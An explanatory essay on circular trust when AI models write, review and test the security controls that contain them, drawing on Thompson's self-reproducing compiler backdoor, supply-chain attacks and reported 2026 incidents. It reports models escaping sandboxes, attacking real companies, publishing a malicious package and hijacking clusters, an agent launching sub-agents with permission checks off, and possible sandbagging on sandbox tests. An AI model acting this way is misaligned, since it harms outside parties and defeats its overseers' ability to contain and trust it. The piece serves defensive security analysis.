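# Circular trust when AI models help secure their own infrastructure

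## What makes the trust circular

Companies that develop large AI models use those models to write software, review changes to it and investigate security warnings. Some of that software protects the models from theft and keeps them from acting outside the limits their developers set. Trust is circular when it relies on a checker whose own reliability depends on the thing it checks. This happens when a model checks its own protections, because those protections are part of what makes the model reliable. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a closely related problem in computer security, in which a compiler (the program that turns written code into a runnable file) passes a hidden fault on to new copies of itself. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether any source of belief can be used to establish its own reliability.

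### A network rule and three copies of one model

Suppose a laboratory stores its newest model on a cluster of linked computers. A backup job is running slowly, and an engineer asks a copy of the model to fix it. The copy proposes a network rule that lets one more machine connect to the computers holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are what a laboratory most needs to protect. A second copy, assigned to review changes, approves the rule. That night the extra machine downloads several large files, and a detection program raises an alert. A third copy, which sorts alerts, finds the approved rule, concludes that it explains the traffic, and dismisses the alert. If the rule was too broad, no person or other tool has had a chance to notice.

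The case is fictional, and real laboratories keep more people involved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not permit Claude Mythos Preview to manage access controls, according to the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Still, the individual steps are close to ordinary work. Jason Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes Claude as the main author and reviewer of the company's code and the first to investigate an alert, with human approval reserved for the most critical code.

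Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable file, which the computer runs and hardly anyone can read. Reading the source code therefore reveals what the executable will do only if the compiler translated it faithfully. Configuration is the settings that control who and what can reach each machine, file or network. The rule in the case is a piece of configuration, and an executable somewhere on the network enforces it. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code or settings, which a reviewer reads before anyone merges it into the shared version. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to contain a model's actions, such as a machine with no route to the internet. An alert is an automatic warning about suspicious-looking activity, and alert triage means deciding which alerts to dismiss and which a person should investigate.

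The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that no unauthorised machine can read the weights, it includes the network rule, the executable that enforces the rule, the compiler that produced the executable, the hardware underneath, and the administrators who can change any of these. Engineers try to keep the trusted base small so that people can examine all of it carefully. If a laboratory accepts a model's approval of the network rule in place of a person's, it adds the model to the trusted base, along with everything the model's judgement depends on: its weights, its training data, and the machines on which the laboratory trained and tested it. Several of these are protected by the same rule that the model approved.

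### The argument in two premises

Written out, the reassurance runs as follows.

1. The protections are sound, because the model checked them.
2. The model's verdict is credible, because its developer trained, tested and ran it behind those protections.

Each premise is plausible on its own. Models do find real flaws in code and settings, and a model whose weights and training data nobody has altered deserves more trust than one whose history is unknown. But each premise depends on the other. If the protections failed during training, there is less reason to trust the model's verdict on them, and if only the model has checked the protections, that verdict is the only evidence that they worked.

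The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. The philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. William Alston, who gave the problem its modern name, used the example of a track record, in which someone notes that a source's many verdicts were all correct and infers that the source is reliable. If that person can check the verdicts only by consulting the same source, the record will look good whether or not the source is reliable.

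In Jonathan Vogel's version, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She repeatedly notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge is accurate, though she has never looked into the tank. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it had a model review a thousand old network rules, had the same model grade the reviews, and published the score.

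Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, saw some value in such arguments and called his results mixed but mostly optimistic. He held that if a source is in fact reliable, its verdicts are justified, and so is a conclusion that someone draws from them. But he objected that a believer in crystal balls can make the same argument, so it doesn't help distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

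That complaint applies directly to the network rule. Imagine two laboratories with identical records. In one, the model is sound and the rule is safe. In the other, the model is compromised, in the broad sense that something has left it disposed to pass rules of this kind when it should not. Both records show a proposal, an approval and a dismissed alert. Bayes' rule puts a number on how little the approval proves:

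odds of compromise after approval = odds before × P(approval if compromised) ÷ P(approval if sound)

Say that the chance of compromise is 1% to begin with and that the model approves such rules 95% of the time in either laboratory. The ratio is then 1, and the chance stays at 1%. A check that passed the compromised arrangement only 10% of the time would bring the chance down to about 0.1%. (The figures are invented; only the ratio matters.)

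In practice the ratio will seldom be exactly 1. Alvin Goldman pointed out that a source that errs at random would reveal its errors by contradicting itself. A second pass by the same model can therefore catch random errors. Circular trust does its harm when errors are systematic, because every copy of the model is liable to make the same mistake, leaving no contradiction to reveal it.

A laboratory can check a model's security work without relying on the model, just as Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. For example, an engineer can try to connect from a forbidden machine and see whether the attempt fails. Perception has no such independent check, because nobody can test eyesight without looking at something. Alston concluded that people have no alternative to the ways of forming beliefs that are firmly rooted in their lives. This is a fair defence of trusting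 perception, but it applies less well to trusting a model. A laboratory that relies on the circle anyway probably does so because of cost or speed, and it could choose to rely on it less.

Published safety arguments do include evidence from outside the circle. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its trust in the Claude models that score its safety tests mainly on dozens of hours of human review of their output. It also cites Claude Opus 4.5's record of behaving as expected in real use. The human review breaks the circle to the extent that the reviewers could recognise a wrong score. The record is weaker support because Claude models did some of the monitoring behind it.

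Outsiders are in a worse position than the company because they cannot see the evidence that would break the circle. The office of US Representative Casar raised this objection in a letter to Anthropic about three security incidents. Anthropic had said that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. The letter calls this an assertion that nobody outside the company can evaluate while Anthropic withholds the logs.

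### Honest error, tampering and misalignment

A protection that a model wrongly approves may be faulty for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Honest error is the most ordinary problem, and it has the best evidence. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI models write Ansible code, which configures machines automatically, to set up two common server programs. They checked 278 results against a standard security checklist. Without security guidance, every model produced code with security weaknesses. The study tested writing, not reviewing, so it does not prove that the models would have approved each other's weaknesses. It does make a shared blind spot plausible, particularly when the same model writes and reviews a network rule, because the author and reviewer then have more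 in common than any two of the 16 models.

People make such errors too, and a model may then review the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case. To find out what the filters had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read all 62 that remained, along with 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal a model's false alarms but shows little about its misses, since a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 passed over would not be among them. Anthropic handled this problem better when it checked the Claude models that grade other Claude models. Researchers picked a substantial minority of those transcripts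 by random sampling, text searches and other methods that do not depend on a model's scores.

Tampering by an outsider differs because the attacker chooses the fault. The attacker might steal a password and alter a setting, or might use data poisoning, which means planting training examples that teach the model a harmful response to some rare cue. Anthropic has measures against poisoning but cannot definitively rule it out, and it expects such narrowly targeted behaviour to be especially hard to catch. If an attacker had taught the model in the opening case to accept any rule that names a certain machine, the copy that reviewed the rule and the copy that dismissed the alert would both have learned this. The altered model would also be inspecting the protections that should have kept the attacker away from the training data.

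Misalignment is a model acting on aims or habits its developer did not intend. A habit of working around obstacles is enough, even without a plan. Misalignment can also include sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, for example by missing a flaw it could have found. Anthropic acknowledges that low-level sandbagging may look like innocent error, so a missed flaw alone does not show whether the model missed it on purpose. The company found no evidence of coherent hidden goals in Mythos Preview and in April 2026 rated the overall risk from misaligned actions very low. In August it raised its broad estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

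Causes can also combine. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An honest error, a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner, had left internet access open. The models then took harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which Anthropic counts as an alignment failure. Anthropic has since argued that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers and that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail. This principle is sound as long as the layers fail separately, but when the model also checks the infrastructure, a single fault in the model can weaken both the infrastructure and the model's own behaviour.

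### Three loops

The circle takes a different shape depending on what the model checks.

In the self-checking loop, a model reviews work that it or another copy of it produced. Clinton says Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and a Claude model also reviews proposed changes. The danger is that the author and reviewer both miss the same fault, which may be in any part of the software and remains until another check finds it.

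The containment loop concerns the model's own surroundings, including its sandbox, the network rules around its weights and the alerts about its behaviour. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes and takes some comfort from the results, "absent consistent sandbagging on vulnerability discovery". The exercise cannot establish that this condition holds. A fault here is more serious than an ordinary bug because it can let the model, or whoever has tampered with it, reach more, possibly including the records an investigator would check for the fault.

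In the succession loop, a model helps to make the next one. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked whether any of its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, encouraged the pursuit of power. It had no precise definition to test against, so it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each environment from 0 to 100. The scoring failed to run for a small minority, and none of the rest scored above 18. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot, Opus 4.6 may have trained on environments whose problems Opus 4.5 missed, and retiring Opus 4.5 would not undo that training.

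The opening case involves the self-checking and containment loops. It would also involve the succession loop if the machines the rule exposed held training data for the laboratory's next model.

### Questions for any remedy

Adding a check does not by itself break the circle, because the new check may depend on the same model in another way. People can find such a dependence by asking what the check compares with what, what they must still trust for the result to mean anything, and which faults the check would miss.

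These questions have discouraging answers for the reviewing copy in the opening case. The copy compares the text of the rule with its own understanding of what the rule is for. People must still trust the weights it shares with the copy that wrote the rule, and the software that showed it the proposal. It would miss any error that both copies are prone to make.

A simple connection test, of the kind Anthropic runs on some changes to its infrastructure, can reduce this circularity. A program takes a written list of pairs of machines that should not be able to exchange traffic and checks that they cannot. People must trust the list, the program and the machine that reports the result, but they don't need to judge the model's character. The test would miss a dangerous connection that isn't on the list, and if the model wrote the list, the trust is circular again.

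## How a compromised compiler hides in its successors

A version of this problem arose with compilers half a century ago. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so programmers use the old compiler to build the new one. People who doubt an executable can usually read its source code and recompile it. But if the executable is the compiler itself, recompiling it means relying on the program they doubt.

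### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

In 1974 the US Air Force published a security evaluation of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. The two evaluators, Karger and Schell, wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Multics was the most secure operating system available in the industry at the time, but that they had still found significant weaknesses in it.

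One of their concerns was the trap door, a hidden way in that an attacker plants for later use. An attacker can put one directly into an executable, where nobody reading the source code will see it. The evaluation suggested that customers could remove these trap doors by recompiling the system from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code for that purpose. But the evaluation also pointed out that an attacker could put a trap door in the compiler. The compiler would then add trap doors to the operating system while compiling it. It would also detect when it was compiling itself and copy its own trap door into the new compiler.

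Karger and Schell didn't build such a compiler, but they tested whether a manufacturer would unknowingly ship a simpler trap door. They planted one in the Multics development system at MIT and left it one instruction short of being harmful. Honeywell delivered it to a computer in the Pentagon. The published evaluation contained a hint about it, but nobody found the trap door until roughly a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

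Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the compiler idea the subject of his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. In the printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help him identify the document. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

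### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with the student puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The program seems to need a complete quotation of itself, which would have to include the quotation, and so on without end. The solution is to store the program's text once, with a gap where the stored text belongs, and print it twice, once as ordinary code and once as the data that fills the gap. Thompson's next steps relied on the fact that another program can easily write such a program, and that it can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else.

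He then showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source code no longer contains. His example was the vertical tab, an invisible character that C programmers write as `\v`. The compiler has to translate this symbol into the character's number, which is 11. Its source code can define the symbol in terms of itself, as "replace `\v` with `\v`", but only if the compiler that translates the source already contains the number. When the symbol is new, the programmer therefore writes the number 11 into the source, compiles it, installs the result, and then replaces the number with the circular definition. From then on, every new compiler gets the number from the one before it, although the number no longer appears in the source. This use is harmless, but an attacker can use the same mechanism to pass on something else.

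Thompson's last stage combined the two ideas. He altered the compiler to recognise the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords, and deliberately miscompile it. The resulting login program accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that recognised the source of the compiler itself and used the self-reproducing technique to insert both changes into each new copy. After compiling the altered source once with a clean compiler, Thompson could install the result and delete both changes from the source, because the installed compiler would still insert them whenever it compiled a new version of itself.

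Russ Cox, a programmer who has worked on the Go language, later ran Thompson's original code on an emulated copy of 1970s Unix. The file sizes in this table come from Cox (2023), *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

| What someone compiles | Source code | Compiler used | Resulting executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler, before the attack | Clean | Clean | Clean, 10,724 bytes |
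| The compiler, during the attack | Altered | Clean | Compromised, 12,918 bytes |
| The compiler, after the attacker restores its source | Clean | Compromised | Compromised, 12,918 bytes |
| The login program, after the attack | Clean | Compromised | Accepts the secret password |

The attacker restores the compiler's original source code after the attack, so reading it cannot reveal whether the installed executable is compromised. Recompiling the source doesn't reveal this either. In Cox's run, the first rebuilt compiler differed from the installed one only in a few bytes that recorded the name of the source file, and after one more round the two matched exactly. A match shows only that the compiler reproduces itself, which a compromised compiler also does, so an engineer who made this comparison might have been falsely reassured.

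Many compiler projects routinely run a similar check by repeatedly compiling the compiler with itself and confirming that the result stops changing. Wheeler (2009) notes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this "bootstrap test" finds many accidental errors, but a maliciously altered compiler can pass it. An engineer who had kept a clean compiler from before the attack would have a better chance of noticing it, because the same source would compile to 10,724 bytes with the old compiler and 12,918 with the new one. Wheeler's own test makes a similar comparison using a second, independent compiler.

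Other obvious checks also fail. Ordinary testing finds nothing wrong with the login program unless a tester types the secret password. Checking the executable by hand against the source is impractical for a large compiler that changes often, and it requires a disassembler, a tool that turns the executable into readable instructions. According to Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler so that the hidden code would not show up there. Switching to a language that uses an interpreter instead of a compiler doesn't solve the problem, because the interpreter is itself an executable that somebody had to produce.

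Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have targeted an assembler, a loader or the microcode inside a processor, and that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels. Nobody can write every program and design every chip they use, so a more practical rule is to look for evidence about the compiler that does not come from the compiler itself.

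### What Thompson built

In the lecture, Thompson described a bug he had planted in the compiler but did not say who had used that compiler. Some readers were unsure whether he had built it. When Cox announced that he had the code, Garcia replied on a Unix history mailing list (*trusting trust code*, 2023) that he had always wondered if it was only a thought experiment.

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson remarked that he had been waiting since the lecture for someone to ask for the code. Cox emailed him in September to ask for it, and Thompson sent it. The code was also on an old tape whose contents a Unix archivist had published that July, but nobody had noticed it there. It consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. The files date from June 1975, years before the lecture.

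Cox was surprised at how simple Thompson's code was, having expected something intricate deep in the compiler. The code works on the text of a program as the compiler reads it, looking for a few particular lines and adding its own text next to them. It does nothing when a programmer asks to see the text at that stage, because the additions would be visible. To show that the idea still worked, Cox wrote a version for the modern Go compiler. After he deleted his changes from the source and rebuilt the compiler, the hidden behaviour was still there.

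Thompson says he let another group take the original compiler "in a very controlled sense" and watched whether they found the backdoor. Cox concludes from several accounts that this was the PWB group, also at Bell Labs, and that its login program was eventually compromised too. The group became suspicious because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code added a stray byte to the stored text with every copy. The group broke the backdoor's ability to copy itself and ended up with a clean compiler.

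Accounts differ on how much the group understood. John Mashey says the group discovered the backdoor, while Thompson says they broke it without learning what it was. Wheeler's statement that nobody ever detected the attack is too strong, because the group at least noticed a symptom. All the accounts agree that the compiler went no further than PWB. A rumour that the altered login program reached another company, where someone used it under the name "kt", doesn't fit the code, because the secret password worked only for existing user accounts.

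### Attacks on real build tools

To build a program, developers gather the source code, compile it, link the result to ready-made libraries, and package it for release. Attackers have interfered at each of these steps. Wheeler counts an attack as a trusting-trust attack only if a compromised compiler produces further compromised compilers and the attacker tries to make this continue by itself. None of the best-known cases meets that definition, though one comes close.

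Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of the backdoor in xz, a widely used set of compression tools, was only in the source code archives packaged for release as versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Most of the malicious code was in the shared repository, where other developers could follow changes, but it was disguised as test files, as Patrakov (2024) pointed out when reposting the links to them. The part found only in the archives altered the build so that it extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished library. Freund found the attack without looking for one, after noticing over several weeks that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. The backdoor did not reproduce itself, so a release built without the tampered files would have been clean.

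The SolarWinds attackers interfered with compilation without changing the compiler. SolarWinds makes Orion, which large organisations use to manage their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a tool the attackers installed on the company's build system. When an Orion build started, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, according to findings quoted in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021). It also had safeguards against breaking the build, since a failure might have alerted the developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the tool restored the original file when the build ended.

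Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the attackers first entered the development environment on 4 September 2019 and tested their method before using it. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network. As in Thompson's attack, anyone who read the stored source would have found nothing wrong. But here the compiler correctly translated the source it received and passed nothing on to later compilers. Engineers could have exposed the swap by compiling the stored source on a clean machine, provided the build was reproducible, meaning that the same source always produced the same file.

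In 2015, the XcodeGhost malware infected iOS apps during linking, even though the developers' own source code was clean. Xcode is Apple's official tool for writing apps, and some developers in China had downloaded copies from Baidu's file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* explains that somebody had added a malicious file to those copies. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* reports that a changed settings file then made the linker include the malicious file in every app built with those copies.

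The infected apps passed Apple's review, according to MacRumors' *What You Need to Know About iOS Malware XcodeGhost* (2015). Chinese developers raised the alarm on social media, and researchers at Alibaba analysed the malware and named it. Apple removed the apps it knew about and helped developers rebuild them with the genuine Xcode, according to a statement quoted in Paganini's *Apple App Store suffers its first large-scale attack* (2015). Rebuilding was enough because an infected app did not alter any copy of Xcode.

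Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, spread from one set of development tools to another. It targeted Delphi, a programming environment in which nearly every program uses the same small library file. When someone ran an infected program, it looked for a Delphi installation on the machine. If it found one, it compiled an altered version of the library file and then deleted the altered source (Kaspersky Lab, 2009). Every program that Delphi produced on that machine afterwards carried the virus and could infect another developer's machine.

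A programmer named Aleksandr Alekseev identified the virus on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. Infected files dated from as early as November or December 2008. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the virus had escaped notice because it did nothing except spread. By then it had infected popular programs, including some that security companies had listed as safe. It had even infected programs for stealing bank details, whose developers had presumably compiled them with infected copies of Delphi.

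One infected program, the messaging client QIP, checked its integrity each time it started by using a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. The virus had entered during compilation, so the checksum was calculated from the infected version. QIP therefore passed the check while infected and failed it after an antivirus tool removed the virus.

Like Thompson's code, Induc survived when a programmer recompiled clean source with the same tools. In *Win32/Induc.C*, Lipovský (2011) wrote that Thompson's lecture appeared to have influenced Induc. But Induc altered a library rather than the compiler program and spread when people ran infected software, whereas Thompson's code passed from each compiler to the next without having to infect another machine. Replacing one library file would therefore clean a Delphi installation, at least until someone ran another infected program on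 that machine. Securelist doubted in 2009 that criminals would adopt the technique, since easier attacks were available. Within two years, a new version of Induc was downloading other malware, including a password stealer.

Cox likewise argues that attackers have far easier ways to tamper with software than Thompson's backdoor. That is probably the main reason for the lack of confirmed cases, but a successful attack of Thompson's kind would also be unlikely to appear in any list. When people have noticed hidden code, it has often been because of a side effect, such as an odd error at General Motors, a growing file at Bell Labs, or slow logins in the case of xz. A more careful attacker might have avoided all of these.

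### What the attack needs, and whether it is fragile

An attacker must first gain access to a compiler's executable, which Wheeler considers harder than writing the malicious code. He argues that the attack then depends on triggers, payloads and non-discovery. A trigger is the condition that sets off the hidden code, such as recognising the source of the login program, and a payload is the code that then does the damage. The attack needs at least one trigger that serves the attacker's goal and another that recognises the compiler itself, or it will disappear the next time someone recompiles the compiler. Non-discovery means that the victims don't notice the attack for long enough to make the effort worthwhile.

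Critics can object that such an attack is fragile, because programmers keep changing a compiler's source code and the attacker has to predict what future versions will look like. If the hidden code fails to recognise a new version, the compiler built from it will be clean. If the hidden code reacts to the wrong program, it may cause a fault that someone investigates. Thompson's code supports this objection. It depended on finding particular lines of text, so a programmer who reworded one for an unrelated reason could have ended the attack. It also could not have reproduced itself in the Unix release of June 1974, because the compiler's source file was missing a single character at the start.

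Wheeler replies that an attacker can include many narrow triggers and payloads, so that some still work when others fail. As an invented example, suppose that a trigger for recognising the compiler has an 80% chance of surviving each new release. A single trigger then has about an 11% chance of lasting ten releases. With five triggers that fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is about 43%, though it would be lower if the triggers depended on the same part of the source. The extra triggers help the attacker, but on these numbers the attack still probably dies out.

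Wheeler's stronger argument is that an attacker who already controls systems built with the compiler can use that access to return and replace triggers that have stopped working. A malfunction may also look like an ordinary compiler bug, which programmers work around without looking for its cause. Wheeler accepts that each additional trigger and each return visit gives the victims another chance to discover the attack.

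The fragility of the hidden code is a reason to expect fewer long-lived attacks on compilers that change quickly. It is less reassuring when a compiler's source rarely changes or the attacker needs only a few months of access. Defenders also cannot tell from the source whether the compiler still contains the hidden code, because the source looks the same either way.

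## Configuring and testing the systems that contain the model

Thompson's hidden code was in an executable, which few people can read. Configuration is usually plain text, so a wrong setting is easier to spot. But laboratories change their settings constantly, and one wrong line can connect a sandbox to the internet. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached systems that should have been closed to them.

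### From a request to a live setting

The network rule mentioned earlier, which lets one more machine connect to the computers holding the weights, goes through several steps before and after it takes effect. A model can take part in all of them.

| Step | What happens | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer asks for a faster backup | Decide which setting to change |
| Draft | Someone writes the rule in a shared file | Write the rule |
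| Review | Someone else reads the pull request | Approve it or object |
| Test | A program checks what the rule would allow | Write the test, run it or report the result |
| Apply | A deployment program sends the rule to live machines | Start the deployment, or change a live machine directly |
| Operation | The rule works alongside all the others | Look for weaknesses, or alter settings if its permissions allow |

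Writing the rule is the least dangerous of these steps, because review and testing come afterwards. Applying it is the most dangerous, because an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) can skip both checks if it can change a live machine directly. So it matters that Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, although Anthropic says it occasionally gives the model relatively sensitive internal access. For its most autonomous internal uses, the company either runs the agent in a sandbox or has another program block risky actions. In April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these safeguards.

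A system can also become unsafe without any single bad change. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone not realising that a change affects security. A human or model reviewer who reads each pull request separately may approve them all and miss the gap they create together.

### A model that tests its own sandbox

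Anthropic acknowledged in April that its sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured in ways that would let an attacker as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It was increasingly using Mythos Preview to look for such weaknesses. On that basis, Anthropic expected the model to be "somewhat likely" to fail if it tried to break out, for instance to run its own jobs on the company's clusters, but only "absent consistent sandbagging".

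The simplest case of circular trust is a model testing the sandbox meant to contain it. A laboratory builds a sandbox so that it doesn't have to rely on the model's good behaviour. But if its evidence that the sandbox works is that the model looked for a way out and reported none, the laboratory is still relying on the model to search thoroughly and report honestly.

The practice is still useful, mainly because of the flaws it finds. When the model reports a way out of the sandbox, an engineer can reproduce it and close it, whatever the model's motives. A report of no flaws is harder to interpret. The sandbox may be sound, the flaws may be too hard for the model to find, or the model may have held back. Flaws that are too hard for the model to find are less of a concern, since a model that can't find a flaw when asked probably can't exploit it either. In this respect the model is a better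 tester than a weaker tool, whose failure to escape would be weak evidence of what the model could do.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a sandbox has a serious hole, and that a model trying its best would find such a hole 80% of the time. If the model tries and finds nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 8%. If it is holding back, the chance stays at 30%, because it would report nothing whether or not there was a hole. The test is therefore least informative when the model is working against its developer, which is when containment matters most. A laboratory could measure the model's effort by planting known flaws in a copy of the sandbox and counting how many it reports. This would detect a model that makes little effort in general, but not one that could tell the planted flaws from the real ones and reported only the planted ones.

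The incidents of 2026 suggest that a different kind of model is the more immediate problem. In its own cases, Anthropic found that models pursued the assigned task recklessly, but it found no evidence that they had goals beyond it. Such a model leaves its sandbox because doing so helps it finish the task. If the task is to find holes in the sandbox, it should look for them just as hard, so using the model to test the sandbox works fairly well against the behaviour that laboratories have seen.

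Even a test conducted honestly can have too few runs to find a hole. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular hole, 20 test runs have a 2% chance of finding it, while 5,000 runs in a later evaluation have a more than 99% chance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated its sandbox before its models escaped in July. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws and shared what they found, and those that spent more effort on their tasks were more likely to take part.

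Anthropic now asks outside partners to have each model probe its sandbox at length before they evaluate the model. The model first reads the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Someone has to check the second sandbox too, but it can be simpler than the first because it needs to let less through.

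### Who made the faulty setting

People made the faulty setting behind the three Claude incidents mentioned earlier, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, and neither company knew this.

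As a result, the models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in another of the same partner's evaluations, so faults of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months.

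There is no sign that a model had written or approved the setting, so circular trust did not cause these failures. Before each evaluation, a simple program could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox and raised an alarm if it succeeded. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The company initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It has since put more weight on the models' conduct, but still believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

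Responsibility is harder to divide in a case inside Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's logging and automated monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI. Old standing instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out through the deletion, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises section 5.2.5 of the company's report.

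A person presumably wrote the old instructions, but a model applied them each time it started another agent. The setting went straight to live machines, so a reviewer of pull requests would have had no chance to object. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but without a log it cannot confirm this or rule out something worse than an honest error. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

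At OpenAI, the models changed settings themselves, although people had left them an indirect route to the internet. The company was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes without direct internet access, but it let agents install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to their tasks.

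They also attacked OpenAI's own systems. From 9 July, one run replaced the package service's stored copy of a trusted test environment with one that the agent controlled. The replacement had different contents under the same name, like the source file that attackers swapped at SolarWinds. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded the false copy.

Two more break-ins followed on 19 July. In one, agents used a publicly known operating system flaw to take control of the machine running their sandbox and could then reach connected systems. In a separate run, agents based on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. They took full control of a research cluster, then changed OpenAI's cloud settings in a way that may have opened some internal systems to internet traffic.

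Repairs made before any of these attacks had given little protection. OpenAI had discovered a break-in on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed the evaluations two days later. By 8 July agents had got online again by another route. Fixing every flaw found by tests or incidents does not show that few flaws remain.

The problem may extend beyond cybersecurity tests, in which a laboratory expects its models to attack something. In May, an OpenAI agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet tried to break through the package service to reach linked files. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, considers cheating outside cybersecurity tests more concerning. A laboratory that seals off only its cybersecurity tests would therefore leave many capable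 agents in weaker sandboxes.

OpenAI has since added controls intended to stop a program in a sandbox from changing its own network boundaries. It also enforces those boundaries both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. The cluster layer matters because an agent that has taken over its machine can change any setting enforced on that machine.

### Testing what must never change

A security invariant is a statement that must stay true whatever else changes. The connection test described earlier checks a list of these invariants. Anthropic's example is that two machines must not be able to send each other network traffic. The test runs automatically on new infrastructure code, so a laboratory can reject a change if a message gets through. A new rule that is too broad fails the test whether the cause was honest error, tampering or misalignment.

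The OpenAI incident shows how such a test can pass while containment fails. The sandboxes could not connect directly to the internet, so a test for that alone would have passed. But they could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. A better invariant would rule out every chain of connections from the sandbox to the outside. A program can search the configuration for such chains, but it will find only those that the settings allow. The package service was supposed only to fetch software, but a flaw in it let agents send other requests through it. A more cautious approach is to assume that an attacker can take over any service the sandbox can reach, and to count all of that service's connections as the sandbox's own.

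It is also hard to decide what to put on the list. A cluster of 1,000 machines has 499,500 possible pairs, and nobody will write an invariant for each. It is easier to forbid every connection and list the exceptions. If someone forgets an exception, a job fails and its owner complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition leaves open a path that may go unnoticed. Anthropic similarly set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default in 2026.

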